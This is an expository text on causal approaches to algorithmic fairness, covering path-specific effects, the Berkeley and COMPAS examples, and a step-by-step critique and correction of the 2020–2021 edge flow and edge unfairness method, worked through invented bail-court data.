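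Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, labelled single edges as fair or unfair. An unfair edge can leave the sensitive attribute directly or come later in the graph. They applied this idea to a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that it rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The software's maker replied that defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both tests treat the records of reoffending as accurate. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, race influences the records along an unfair edge, and software that reproduced the records perfectly would still pass both tests.

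An unfair edge can matter even when it contributes nothing to the gap. In another of their examples, a music school marks women down on an entrance test but not on the final one, and both tests otherwise measure aptitude. Sex has no effect on the final score, so there is no gap for the edge from sex to the entrance test to explain. Predicting the final score from the entrance test would still rank women too low, unless sex were added as an input.

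### The Berkeley admissions case

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female than male applicants to graduate study. As Kilbertus and colleagues recount, the statistician Peter Bickel and his co-authors showed in 1975 that women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women did slightly better than men. The graph has the same shape as the bail graph, with sex (A), department (D) and admission (Y) as nodes and A→Y, A→D and D→Y as edges.

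Researchers generally regard A→Y as unfair. Whether the other two edges are fair depends on how they arose. The imaginary university ignores applicants' sex and has a 14-point gap only because its arts departments admit a smaller share of applicants. If applicants chose freely and science simply had more places, many people would see nothing wrong with either edge. If schools had steered girls away from science, A→D would be unfair, though the university might not be responsible. If the university had cut places in arts because women applied there, D→Y would be unfair. Chiappa and Isaac describe all these possibilities, which are compatible with the same admission records and graph.

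The remedy would depend on which edge is unfair, since the university can restore places in arts but can't easily change what schools tell girls. But A→D and D→Y lie on the same path, and that path accounts for 14 points whichever edge is unfair.

Researchers may qualify their own labels. In the 2018 preprint of their work on corrected cases, Chiappa and Gillam wrote that the effect of sex through department choice at Berkeley "is not unfair". The version published a year later adds "as far as the college is concerned". For Broward County, Nabi and Shpitser assumed, for illustration, that prior convictions were a fair reason, whereas Chiappa and Isaac argue that uneven policing can introduce unfairness into a defendant's arrest record. For this reason, Ravishankar and colleagues, whose edge measures build on this work, call an edge leaving a sensitive attribute only a potential source of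 unfairness. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), treats such deliberate judgement calls as central to the approach.

The department figures don't settle whether Berkeley's edge A→Y was harmless. If a hidden trait influenced both choice of department and admission, comparing men and women within departments would be misleading, as it was with the unrecorded illness in the bail court. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) finds no earlier study that gives a definitive answer when such hidden causes are possible.

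### Verdicts without shares

All these methods help an agency check whether influence along the paths it considers unfair exceeds some tolerance, and most also remove that influence. They assign one number to a whole set of paths. Ravishankar and colleagues complain that an agency can learn from such a result only that discrimination exists, not which edge to work on first.

Opposing influences can also cancel out in a single number. In the additive version, suppose the agency considers both R→J and R→E→J unfair and requires their combined effect to be zero. Judges could meet this requirement by refusing group 1 bail 12 points less often than group 0 at the same employment status, which would offset the 12-point effect through employment. Some people would welcome this as compensation, but the constraint can't distinguish this court from one where group has no influence at all.

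Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) later proposed measures of the proportion of a gap that direct discrimination explains, and tested them on the Adult data. The measures separate one edge's share of the gap from the rest but don't divide the rest among the other edges.

Later research found that the removal procedures can also change edges that nobody objected to. In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear model separately under the constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues and those of Nabi and Shpitser. Both sets of constraints changed the coefficients of such edges, but by different amounts, and there was no reason to prefer either result. The same defect appears in the repaired bail table, where the effect of unemployment on refusal in group 0 rose from 10 points to 34, although the agency had accepted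 E→J as legitimate.

Tang and colleagues propose instead to fit the model without constraints and then replace the value passed along each objectionable edge with a fixed reference value, chosen to benefit the worst-off. In the interacting version, judges would keep their table but treat everybody as a member of group 0. They would refuse 22% of group 0 and 26% of group 1, which is 240 people per 1,000 overall instead of 373. The same edge intervention produces the natural direct effect.

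### Can anyone set race or sex?

Every effect of group membership is a comparison between what happens to people and what would have happened to them in another group. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticized this comparison in 2019 in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. She argues that one could not switch a person's race and leave the rest of the person unchanged, because race is a social category that consists partly of the positions and meanings a society attaches to people.

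Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects to causal graphs, which presuppose that one mechanism can be changed while the others stay intact. In the Berkeley graph, the edge A→D treats being a woman as one thing and applying to certain departments as its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many such "effects" of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If they are right, A→D is not a causal influence, so it has no share of the disparity to estimate, even with unlimited data.

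One reply is to intervene on what the decision-maker perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that interventions on race or gender are hard even to imagine, and suggest intervening on proxies such as names. Nabi and Shpitser cite an audit study that swapped the names on résumés. Zhang and colleagues describe their direct effect as the change in decisions if decision-makers were told that people belonged to the other group. Under this reading, the 0.24 in the bail court is the effect of changing the race recorded in the case file, not the defendant's actual race.

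The reply works well for R→J but much less well for R→E, because a group's employment rate depends on schools, neighbourhoods and employers over many years, and there is no single label to change. A name may also suggest class or religion, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of race.

Another reply is to read the result as a disparity and intervene only on the mediator. The epidemiologist John Jackson developed this approach in *Meaningful Causal Decompositions in Health Equity Research* (2021). The analyst estimates how much a gap would shrink if, for example, employment had the same distribution in both groups. In the interacting version, giving group 1 the employment of group 0 would reduce the gap from 0.28 to a remaining disparity of 0.08. An agency needs this forecast to plan a jobs programme, and it requires assumptions about the effect of a job on judges but none about changing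 anybody's race. The analyst must also declare which characteristics are "allowable", meaning that differences in them may fairly lead to different outcomes, so the method still requires a judgement about fairness.

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, discuss allowable characteristics in a study of differences between hospitals. They split the variance of an outcome into one part per variable, where each part is what that variable adds once the earlier ones are known. The parts add up in any order, whether or not anyone could intervene on the variables, but a causal reading needs further assumptions. In the interacting version, group accounts for 8.5% of the variance in refusals if it comes first, because its part then includes whatever passes through employment. If employment comes first, as an allowable characteristic, group accounts for 5.2%, which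 reflects only the unequal treatment of defendants with the same employment status. Saarela and Karvanen do not average over such orders because each order corresponds to a different question.

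## 2020 and 2021: edge flow and edge unfairness

Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2020), in *A Causal Linear Model to Quantify Edge Flow and Edge Unfairness*, proposed a separate number for every edge that leaves a sensitive attribute. An agency that can carry out only one remedy can use these numbers to rank the edges, which a single number for a whole set of paths doesn't allow. The three researchers presented the method at a workshop on law and machine learning, and Ravishankar and colleagues published a more general version in November 2021. Both versions split each variable's conditional probability table into contributions from the edges that enter the variable, measure how much the table depends on each contribution, and use the result to rank the edges and generate less discriminatory data.

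They assume a Markovian model in which every variable is discrete and observed, every combination of values has positive probability, and the graph and its conditional probability tables are known. The user names the sensitive attributes, and every edge that leaves one is an unfair edge. Sensitive attributes may have causes of their own, which Zhang and colleagues ruled out in 2017.

Their own example is a larger bail model with seven variables: race and gender (three values each), and age, literacy, employment, case history and the bail decision J (two values each). They adapted the graph from a 2011 diagram of judicial decisions by Tyler VanderWeele and Nancy Staudt, replacing the judge's attributes with the defendant's. Race, gender, literacy, employment and case history all influence the decision directly, so the table for J has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 rows. Literacy, employment and case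 history, the legitimate causes, make one joint contribution to J, while race and gender each make their own.

### Edge flow

Edge flow is meant to be the influence that travels along one edge only. The probability of refusal when group is set to 1 also contains what passes through employment, so the 2020 version multiplies that probability by a scaling factor based on the direct effect. For R→J in the three-variable bail graph, the factor is the average over the other groups r′ of

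P(J(r, E(r′)) = j) / P(J(r′, E(r′)) = j)

where J(r, E(r′)) is, as before, the decision on someone whom the judge treats as a member of group r but who has the employment of group r′. Multiplying the factor by P(J=j | do(R=r)) and rescaling the results for refusal and release so that they sum to 1 gives the flow.

In the interacting version, the factor for group 1 is 0.30/0.22 = 1.36 for refusal and 0.70/0.78 = 0.90 for release. Judges refuse half of group 1, so multiplying each factor by 0.5 gives 0.682 and 0.449, and the flow for refusal is 0.682/(0.682 + 0.449) = 0.603. Ravishankar and colleagues conjectured that the scaling weakens the influence of the other paths.

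The 2021 version drops the ratio and uses differences. For each value r of the cause, it averages the direct effect of having r instead of r′, weighting each r′ by how common it is:

d(r, j) = Σ_{r′} P(r′) · [P(J(r, E(r′)) = j) − P(J(r′, E(r′)) = j)]

It then turns these averages into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the sum:

flow(r, j) = exp d(r, j) / Σ_{j′} exp d(r, j′)

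For group 1, the direct effect on refusal is 0.08. Half the defendants belong to the other group, so d is 0.04 for refusal and −0.04 for release, which makes the flow for refusal 0.520. For group 0, the direct effect is −0.24, so d is −0.12 and the flow is 0.440. The table gives the flows along all three edges in the interacting version.

| Edge | Value of the cause | Outcome | Probability when the cause is set | Flow, 2020 | Flow, 2021 |
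|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R→E | group 0 | employed | 0.80 | 0.960 | 0.599 |
| R→E | group 1 | employed | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.401 |
| R→J | group 0 | refused | 0.22 | 0.090 | 0.440 |
| R→J | group 1 | refused | 0.50 | 0.603 | 0.520 |
| E→J | employed | refused | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.440 |
| E→J | unemployed | refused | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.589 |

The 2020 flow along R→E is far more extreme than the probability of employment in each group, although one might expect them to be equal because R→E is the only route from group to employment. The difference arises because the flow multiplies a probability that already contains the direct effect by a factor that contains it again.

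The 2021 flow has the opposite problem. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals 1/(1 + e^(−2d)), and d lies between −1 and 1, so the flow can't fall below 0.119 or rise above 0.881, however strong the edge's influence. An edge with no influence has a flow of 0.5 for both outcomes.

### The linear model of 2020

The next step writes the conditional probability table as a function f of the flows. In the linear model, f is a weighted average. For the small bail graph,

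P(J=j | r, e) ≈ w · flow(r, j) + (1 − w) · flow(e, j)

and the weights come from a least-squares fit to the table. They must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, which keeps the result a probability.

Edge unfairness is the change in f when the flow along the edge is set to 0, divided by the flow and averaged over all combinations of values. In the linear model the change is w times the flow, so edge unfairness is the weight w. Ravishankar and colleagues regarded it as a property of the edge that doesn't depend on the variables' values.

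With the 2020 flows, the fitted weight on R→J is 0.54 in the interacting version. We can test whether this weight tracks discrimination by imagining a third court, where judges ignore group and refuse 20% of employed and 50% of unemployed defendants. Employment is distributed as before.

| Court | Weight on R→J | Fall in the gap if judges treated everyone as group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| judges ignore group | 0.59 | 0 |
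| additive version | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| interacting version | 0.54 | 0.24 |

R→J gets its highest weight in the court where it has no direct effect, for two reasons. First, the scaling factor is 1 when there is no direct effect, so the flow along R→J keeps the full probability of refusal, including the influence that passes through employment. That flow is 0.38 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 0. Second, the flow along E→J ranges from 0.059 to 0.800, while the real refusal rates are 0.2 and 0.5, so the fit has to average it with the flow along R→J, whose values are closer to the middle.

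Nobody would notice the problem from the quality of the fit either. The mean squared error in the third court is about 0.0015, and Ravishankar and colleagues took an error of that order in one of their tests as a sign that a linear model could quantify edge unfairness.

The weight of R→E has to be 1 in the small graph because group is the only cause of employment there. It would be 1 even if both groups had the same employment rate. In the seven-variable graph, employment also depends on age, which could take some of the weight.

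With the 2021 flows, the linear model correctly gives R→J a weight of 0 in the court that ignores group, but it can't fit the interacting version. A weighted average of the flows into J stays between 0.440 and 0.589, while the refusal rates in the table run from 0.2 to 0.7. The best weight, 0.49, leaves a mean squared error of 0.051, worse than the 0.043 from predicting 35% for every category of defendant. The poor fit comes from the narrow range of the flows rather than from the interaction, since the flows fall in the same range in the additive version, where the refusal rates run from 0.2 to 0.6.

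### The non-parametric version

The 2021 paper therefore lets f be any function that returns valid probabilities, and in practice uses a neural network. The 2020 paper had mentioned this option but proved nothing about it. A network can turn a difference between flows of 0.440 and 0.520 into a difference between refusal rates of 30% and 70%, so it can reproduce the interacting table exactly.

Edge unfairness is still the change in f when the flow along the edge is set to 0, divided by the flow, but the average now weights each combination of values by how often it occurs. Setting the flow to 0 is a problem because no court can produce that flow. The lowest possible value is 0.119, and an edge without influence has a flow of 0.5. The table determines f only at the flows that occur, which for R→J and refusal are 0.440 and 0.520.

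Two networks can therefore fit the interacting version perfectly and disagree about how unfair the judges are. Suppose the first network, given a flow of 0 along R→J, returns the refusal rates of group 0. Only the predictions for unemployed members of group 1 change, from 70% to 30%, and these people are 30% of all defendants. Edge unfairness is

0.3 × (0.7 × 0.4/0.520 + 0.3 × 0.4/0.480) = 0.24

If the second network instead continues the downward trend, at a flow of 0 it predicts that judges release every unemployed defendant. The predictions then change by 0.7 for unemployed members of group 1 and by 0.3 for those of group 0, and edge unfairness is 0.47. The data can't determine which network is right, because both make identical predictions about every defendant. A trained network's prediction at a flow of 0 depends on its architecture and the details of training.

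The linear model always gives a definite answer when an edge's flow is set to 0, but that answer is no longer a probability. With a weight of 0.49 on R→J, removing that edge's flow leaves predictions for refusal and release that sum to 0.51.

The supplement to the 2021 paper adds another uncertainty. For the linear model, Ravishankar and colleagues give the edge unfairness of R→J as w multiplied by the number of direct causes of J, but their definition gives w. The extra factor can change how edges rank. In their graph, it would multiply the unfairness of the edge from race to the bail decision by five, because the decision has five direct causes, and that of the edge from race to employment by three.

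### Cumulative unfairness and the upper bound

Cumulative unfairness measures the whole disadvantage of a group, along every route. It is the average total effect of belonging to group s instead of another group s′. The 2020 version takes a plain average over the other groups, which for group 1 in the interacting version is the total effect, 0.28. The 2021 version weights each s′ by its share of the population:

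C(s, y) = Σ_{s′} P(s′) · [P(y | do(s)) − P(y | do(s′))]

This gives 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for group 1 and −0.14 for group 0. The 0.14 is the difference between group 1's refusal rate (50%) and the average rate (36%). Because of the weighting, a small minority that is badly affected has a large cumulative unfairness, while the majority's is close to zero.

Ravishankar and colleagues wanted to show that removing edge unfairness also removes cumulative unfairness. If the linear model describes the tables without error and every edge that leaves a sensitive attribute has weight 0, no table depends on the attribute, so setting it to a different value has no effect. They called this the trivial case.

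Outside the linear case, they wrote, cumulative unfairness can't be expressed in terms of edge unfairness. One reason is that edge unfairness averages absolute changes, so a court that is harsh to group 1 and a court that is harsh to group 0 both get positive numbers, which don't show whether an influence widens or narrows the gap. The 2021 paper therefore gives an upper bound, with a proof not assessed here. According to the theorem, the absolute value of cumulative unfairness never exceeds a quantity built from the edge unfairness of the unfair edges, the flows and the probabilities in the tables, and that quantity is zero when every edge unfairness is zero. The result dates from between the two papers. *Causal Modelling for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal* (Ravishankar, 2020), the announcement of a talk given that October, already promises such a bound.

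### Ranking the edges

A large edge unfairness may matter little for the decision, for example if the edge leads to a variable that judges barely consider. The priority score therefore combines edge unfairness with a second quantity, the potential to mitigate cumulative unfairness. The 2020 version calculates cumulative unfairness from fitted approximations of the tables and takes its derivative with respect to the edge's unfairness. The potential is this derivative, with its sign reversed if cumulative unfairness is negative. A positive potential means a small reduction in the edge's unfairness would bring cumulative unfairness closer to zero.

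The score is a weighted sum of an edge's unfairness and its potential, with weights the user chooses. In the example from 2020, the edge from race to the bail decision has an edge unfairness of 0.3 and a potential of 0.4. The edge from race to literacy has 0.2 and 0.3, and the edge from race to employment has 0.1 and 0.2. With both weights set to 1, the scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the agency should start with the judges. The suggested response is to look for the cause behind the edge, such as a lack of judges from the disadvantaged group.

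Adding edge unfairness and potential is a strange choice. If unfairness is an amount and potential is the effect of removing one unit of it, their product estimates what the agency would gain, at least for small changes. The sum can rank edges differently. An edge with an unfairness of 0.9 and a potential of 0 would score 0.9 and rank above an edge with 0.4 for both, which would score 0.8. Yet removing the first edge's unfairness would achieve nothing, while removing the second's would gain about 0.16.

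The definition also goes wrong when cumulative unfairness is exactly zero. The potential is then the absolute value of the derivative, so it is positive for any edge whose change would disturb the balance. In one court from the previous section, judges offset the group's disadvantage in employment by refusing its members less often, so the gap is zero. Lowering the unfairness of either edge alone would create a gap, yet both edges would receive a positive potential, which raises their priority.

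### Rewriting the data

The last algorithm generates new data with less discrimination. It chooses new weights w for all the tables by minimising

Σ_e U_e + ‖P(V) − P̂(V)‖²

where U_e is the edge unfairness of each unfair edge, P is the original joint distribution and P̂ is the product of the fitted tables. The second term is there to preserve the influence of the legitimate causes.

Ravishankar and colleagues presented their programme as an improvement on the quadratic programme of Zhang and colleagues in two respects. The older programme needs constraints for each pair of groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of sensitive attributes. If race and gender have three values each, there are nine combined groups and 72 ordered pairs. Adding a third attribute with three values would make 27 groups and 702 ordered pairs. The older programme also needs a threshold,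 and the new one doesn't.

The threshold is useful, however, because it limits how much discrimination can remain. The new algorithm minimizes the sum of two quantities with no common unit and does not guarantee any limit on the gap. In the interacting version with the 2020 flows, the second term is so small that minimizing the sum sets the weight on R→J to 0, as intended, but the weight on R→E can't move from 1. The generated data then contain the exaggerated flows along the remaining edges. Employment is 96% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, and judges refuse 5.9% of the employed and 80% of the unemployed, regardless of group. They therefore refuse 8.8% of group 0 and 72.6% of group 1, which widens the gap from 28 points to 64.

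A graph with three variables is a hard test for this algorithm, because the weight on R→E cannot be moved elsewhere in the graph. But the approximations affect the new data in any graph, so an agency would have to compare the old and new refusal rates before publishing anything. According to the talk, Ravishankar based the removal in the 2021 version on the upper bound instead, still without a threshold.

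### Experiments on invented courts

Neither paper tested the method on real data. The experiments used the seven-variable graph, with tables that the researchers generated themselves. Each entry was a weighted sum of scores, one for each direct cause:

P(v | causes) = Σ_A θ_A · λ_A(v)

where the weight θ_A belongs to the edge from A and the score λ_A(v) depends on A's value. The weights sum to 1. They repeated the fit for 625 combinations of weights and checked whether edge unfairness recovered θ.

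The weights fitted in 2020 were close to the true ones. When the true weight on the edge from race to the decision was 0.33, the fitted weight was between 0.33 and 0.40. When all the causes had equal strength, the fitted weights were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Compared with fitting the model without the scaling factor, including it reduced the squared error by 60 to 70% in most of the 625 models. It increased the error in 4% of them, mostly where one cause dominated the decision, for example where race had a weight of 0.81.

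The tables had exactly the form that the linear model assumes, a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1. The additive version of the small bail example can also be written in this form, but the interacting version can't, and none of the 625 models had causes that interact. Ravishankar and colleagues acknowledged that tables with non-linear combinations would need a non-linear model.

The 2021 experiments compared the two kinds of f on 625 models of the same type. Squared errors were mostly between 0.01 and 0.02 for the linear model and between 0.0001 and 0.001 for the neural network. In 2020 the linear errors had mostly been below 0.004, so the new flows seem to have made the linear fit worse, probably because they stay close to 0.5. The network fit better than the linear model but did not recover the weights better. When the true weight on the edge from race to the decision was 0.5,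 the network's edge unfairness was between 0.35 and 0.43. The supplement presents this narrow range as evidence that edge unfairness is a property of the edge. That argument concerns consistency and does not explain why the values are all too low.

Agencies have to estimate the tables from a limited number of records, so both papers also compared edge unfairness calculated from the true tables with edge unfairness calculated from samples. In the 2020 paper, the distance between the two sets of weights was always below 0.04 with more than 1,000 samples. In the 2021 paper, the linear model needed about 1,000 samples for a distance of 0.01, while the non-linear model needed at least 10,000 for a distance of about 0.2. That is half the size of the edge unfairness values the network produced, which were around 0.4. An agency with a few thousand records would therefore have to choose between the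 linear model, which is stable but can't describe the court, and the non-linear model, which is more flexible but whose rankings might be mostly noise.

The 2021 paper also compared cumulative unfairness with its upper bound. The bound followed the actual value only when edge unfairness was small. It gave little information about the amount of discrimination when edge unfairness was large, which is when an agency most needs to know that amount.

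The method seems to have had few successors. The project page of Ravishankar and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras links only to the 2021 paper. Ravishankar moved to New York University and began studying how bias in the sampling of training data leads to biased predictions. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (2023), by Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, addresses this question and tests its answer on the COMPAS data and on New York police records of people stopped and searched. It cites the work on edges in one sentence, among other causal approaches to fairness, and does not use edge flow or edge unfairness.

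## Checking the 2021 theorem that links edge unfairness to total discrimination

The 2021 theorem of Ravishankar and colleagues gives an upper limit on cumulative unfairness, calculated from the edge unfairness of the edges that leave the sensitive attribute. The limit is wrong. In one version of the bail court, judges refuse bail to 45% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, yet the limit is zero. The check below is original and unreviewed, so it shows every step. There seems to be no published correction or reply. The publisher's page for the paper lists none, and their project page still describes the result as proved.

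The theorem's corollary is true, however. If every edge leaving the attribute has zero edge unfairness, cumulative unfairness is zero. The published proof of this relies on the faulty limit, but a shorter proof doesn't use it.

### A direct proof of the corollary

The function f turns the flows into a variable's conditional probability table, and the proof needs it to do so exactly. The edge unfairness of R→J is

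μ = Σ P(r, e, j) · |f(flow along R→J) − f(flow set to 0)| / flow

where the sum runs over all combinations of group, employment and decision.

1. No term in the sum is negative, so if μ is 0, every term is 0.
2. Every combination of values occurs, so no P(r, e, j) is 0. The flow is positive and finite. The difference between the two values of f must therefore be 0 in every term.
3. For employed defendants, f at flow 0 equals the refusal rate of group 0 and also the refusal rate of group 1, so the two rates are equal. The same holds for unemployed defendants, so the table for J doesn't depend on R.
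4. If R→E also has zero edge unfairness, the same argument shows that both groups have the same employment rate.
5. P(J=1 | do(R=r)) is a sum of products of entries from these two tables. None of them depends on r, so the total effect is 0, and cumulative unfairness is an average of total effects.

The argument treats one edge at a time, so it works for any number of edges and sensitive attributes. Ravishankar and colleagues proved the linear case in 2020, and this argument extends it to any f.

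Step 2 requires the data to contain every combination of values. In the earlier example of religious belief, which literacy may influence, suppose that every literate defendant is a non-believer and every illiterate one a believer, with equal numbers of each. Judges refuse 20% of both groups. They would refuse 60% of literate believers and 20% of illiterate non-believers, but neither group exists. Edge unfairness averages over combinations that occur, so it can be 0 here. Yet judges would refuse 40% of defendants if everybody were a believer, compared with 20% if nobody were.

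An exact f doesn't always exist, although both papers state as a theorem that it does. The 2020 argument is that it is reasonable to model the table as a function of the flows because both involve the same edges. Suppose half of each group has a job, and judges refuse the unemployed in group 1 and the employed in group 0 but release everybody else. Neither group nor employment has any effect on average, so every flow into J is 0.5. The function therefore receives the same input for all four kinds of defendant and has to return the same refusal rate for each, but the real rate is 0 for two kinds and 1 for the other two.

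### A court that breaks the limit

Equation 17 of the 2021 paper, which defines the limit, multiplies together one factor for each variable other than the sensitive attribute. A variable's factor is a sum over the unfair edges that enter it, and each term of that sum contains the edge's unfairness. For group 1 in the small bail graph, this comes to

limit = P(R=0) · Σₑ [K_E(e) · μ_{R→E}] · [K_J(e) · μ_{R→J}]

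The multiplier K for a table entry is the flow for group 1 divided by the probability of that combination in group 1, plus the same ratio for group 0. The two edge unfairnesses are multiplied, so the limit is 0 if either of them is 0.

If we change only the employment rates in the interacting version, so that half of each group has a job, the judges refuse 50 of the 250 employed defendants in group 0 and 75 of the 250 unemployed, which is 25%. In group 1 they refuse 50 of the 250 employed and 175 of the 250 unemployed, which is 45%. The total effect is 0.20. Cumulative unfairness for group 1 is this effect multiplied by group 0's share of the population, one half, which gives 0.10.

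Group has no effect on employment here, so the flow along R→E is 0.5 for both groups. The constant function f = 0.5 reproduces the employment table exactly. With this f, setting the flow to 0 changes nothing, so R→E correctly has an edge unfairness of 0. The limit is therefore also 0, and the theorem implies that 0.10 is at most 0, which is false.

The limit also fails when the judges are fair and employment is not. In the court from the previous section where judges ignore group, an f that ignores the flow along R→J fits the judges' table exactly, so the limit is 0. But the total effect is 0.12 and cumulative unfairness is 0.06. The limit can therefore fail whenever a single edge accounts for the whole gap, which is the simplest case an agency could face.

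A variable that no sensitive attribute influences causes a further problem, because its factor is an empty sum, which is 0. If the agency added defendants' ages to the bail graph, with an arrow from age to the decision, the limit would be 0 for every possible court. The seven-variable graph of Ravishankar and colleagues includes age, which race and gender can hardly cause, yet their experiment produced positive limits. Their program presumably skipped such variables.

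### The missing terms

The error is in the step from line (35) to line (36) of the proof that Ravishankar and colleagues give in their supplement. For one value of employment, let c be what f returns when the flow from the attribute is 0. Let a be the most by which group 1's table entry can exceed c, and b the most by which group 0's can fall below it, both calculated from edge unfairness. Line (35) then limits the difference between the groups by

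(c_E + a_E)(c_J + a_J) − (c_E − b_E)(c_J − b_J)

Multiplying this out gives

c_E(a_J + b_J) + c_J(a_E + b_E) + a_E·a_J − b_E·b_J

but line (36) has only a_E·a_J + b_E·b_J. The first two terms have disappeared. They represent the influence of one edge while the other table stays as it is, which is the main part of most gaps. With a single table to multiply, the c's do cancel and the step is correct, which may be how the mistake arose.

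In the court where half of each group has a job, a_E and b_E are both 0. The correct expression then reduces to c_E(a_J + b_J), with c_E = 0.5, and this whole term is missing from line (36).

Restoring the terms gives a limit that is true for this court but too loose to be useful. If f at flow 0 returns the refusal rates of either group, the edge unfairness of R→J is 0.194 and the corrected limit is 1.41. But cumulative unfairness can't exceed 0.5 when the groups are equally large. The limit is so loose because a and b divide by the probability of each combination of values, and some combinations are rare.

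These divisions also help explain how testing could have missed the error. In this court, the published limit is 58.3 × μ_{R→E} × μ_{R→J}. With μ_{R→J} at 0.194, the limit drops below the true 0.10 only if μ_{R→E} is less than about 0.009. If a neural network returned an employment rate of 49% instead of 50% at flow 0, R→E would have an edge unfairness of 0.02, and the theorem would appear to hold.

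Line (34) contains a smaller error. It replaces each probability in the second product with a lower bound, on the assumption that this lowers the product. But lower bounds can be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3 and their lower bounds are −0.5 and −0.6, the product rises from 0.06 to 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 instead of 0.06 makes the result too small to serve as an upper bound. Replacing negative lower bounds with 0 would fix this.

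### What the error does to the ranking

The 2021 version of the potential to mitigate is the derivative of the limit with respect to an edge's unfairness. Since the limit is a product, the derivative for one edge contains the other edge's unfairness but not its own. In the court where half of each group has a job, the potential of R→J is 58.3 × μ_{R→E} = 0, although R→J is the only source of the gap. The potential of R→E is 58.3 × 0.194 = 11.3, although group has no influence on employment.

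With both weights in the priority score set to 1, R→E scores 11.3 and R→J scores 0.19. An agency that followed the list would fund a jobs programme for a group that already has as many jobs as the other, and do nothing about the judges.

### A limit that does hold

Changing one table at a time gives a valid bound. The total effect compares a court where both tables use group 0's entries with one where both use group 1's. In a third court, between these two, employment follows group 1 but the judges still treat everybody as group 0.

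Moving from the starting court to the middle one changes only the employment table. For a yes-or-no variable, the distance between two distributions is the difference between their probabilities of a yes. For variables with more values, it is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) shows that two distributions at distance d have 1 − d of their probability in common. We can therefore match the people in the two courts so that all but a share d have the same employment status. The judges use the same table in both courts, so people with the same status face the same chance of refusal, and the refusal rate can't change by more than d.

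Moving from the middle court to the last changes only the judges' table. Nobody's chance of refusal changes by more than the largest difference between the two groups in that table, so neither does the overall rate. Adding the two steps gives

|TE| ≤ Σ_V (largest change in V's table when the attribute changes)

where V runs over the variables that the attribute influences directly, and the change in each table is the largest over all values of the variable's other causes.

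In the court where half of each group has a job, the employment table doesn't change, and the largest change in the judges' table is 0.4, for the unemployed. The limit is 0.4 and the total effect is 0.20. For cumulative unfairness we halve both, so the limit is 0.2 and the true value is 0.10.

A change in employment matters only as far as the judges respond to employment. We can therefore refine the limit with little extra work by multiplying the change in the employment table by the largest effect that a job has on the decision in either group. The table gives the limits with and without this refinement.

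| Court | Largest change, employment table | Largest change, judges' table | Simple limit | Refined limit | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| additive version | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| interacting version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| judges ignore group | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| half of each group has a job | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The refined limit is exact in the two courts without interaction. With interaction it is too high, because it assumes that the judges' largest difference applies to everyone. Averaging over the people affected instead gives an exact share of the gap at each step, but the shares then depend on which table changes first, as they did for the natural effects. Taking the largest change removes that dependence but gives a looser limit.

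None of this is deep. A Bayesian network is a graph with conditional probability tables, such as the bail graph. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) calls it well known that two balanced networks with the same graph and similar tables have similar distributions. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020), which concerns neural networks that generate artificial data, uses the same kind of intermediate distribution to split the distance between two Bayesian networks into local parts.

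An agency could also start from the result it wants. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes how to find every change to one table that raises a chosen probability to a required level, and how to choose the one that alters the whole distribution least by the paper's own measure of distance. If the agency wants judges to release 65% of group 1 instead of 55% in the court where half of each group has a job, lowering the refusal rate for the group's unemployed members from 70% to 50% would be enough.

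### Two exact fits, two values of edge unfairness

Even with the corrected limit, edge unfairness still depends on what f returns at flow 0, which the data don't determine. The first network in the previous section returns group 0's refusal rates at flow 0, and in the original interacting version it gives R→J an edge unfairness of 0.237.

If f at flow 0 returns group 1's rates instead, the only predictions that change are those for unemployed members of group 0, from 30% to 70%. They are 10% of defendants, so edge unfairness is

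0.1 × (0.3 × 0.4/0.440 + 0.7 × 0.4/0.560) = 0.077

Both functions fit every entry in the table, and nothing in the definition favours one group's rates over the other's.

The 0.077 for R→J is the lowest value possible. The highest is 1.40, which results if f at flow 0 predicts that judges refuse everyone with a job and release everyone without one. Such a function is absurd, but it fits the data perfectly, and other functions give every value in between. For R→E the range is 0.37 to 1.13. The ranges overlap, so the data alone can't determine which edge ranks first. With either group's rates as the value at flow 0, R→E ranks above R→J, although equal treatment by the judges would reduce group 1's refusals more than equal employment would (0.24 against 0.20). With the network from the previous section that releases every unemployed defendant at flow 0, R→J scores 0.47 and can rank above R→E.

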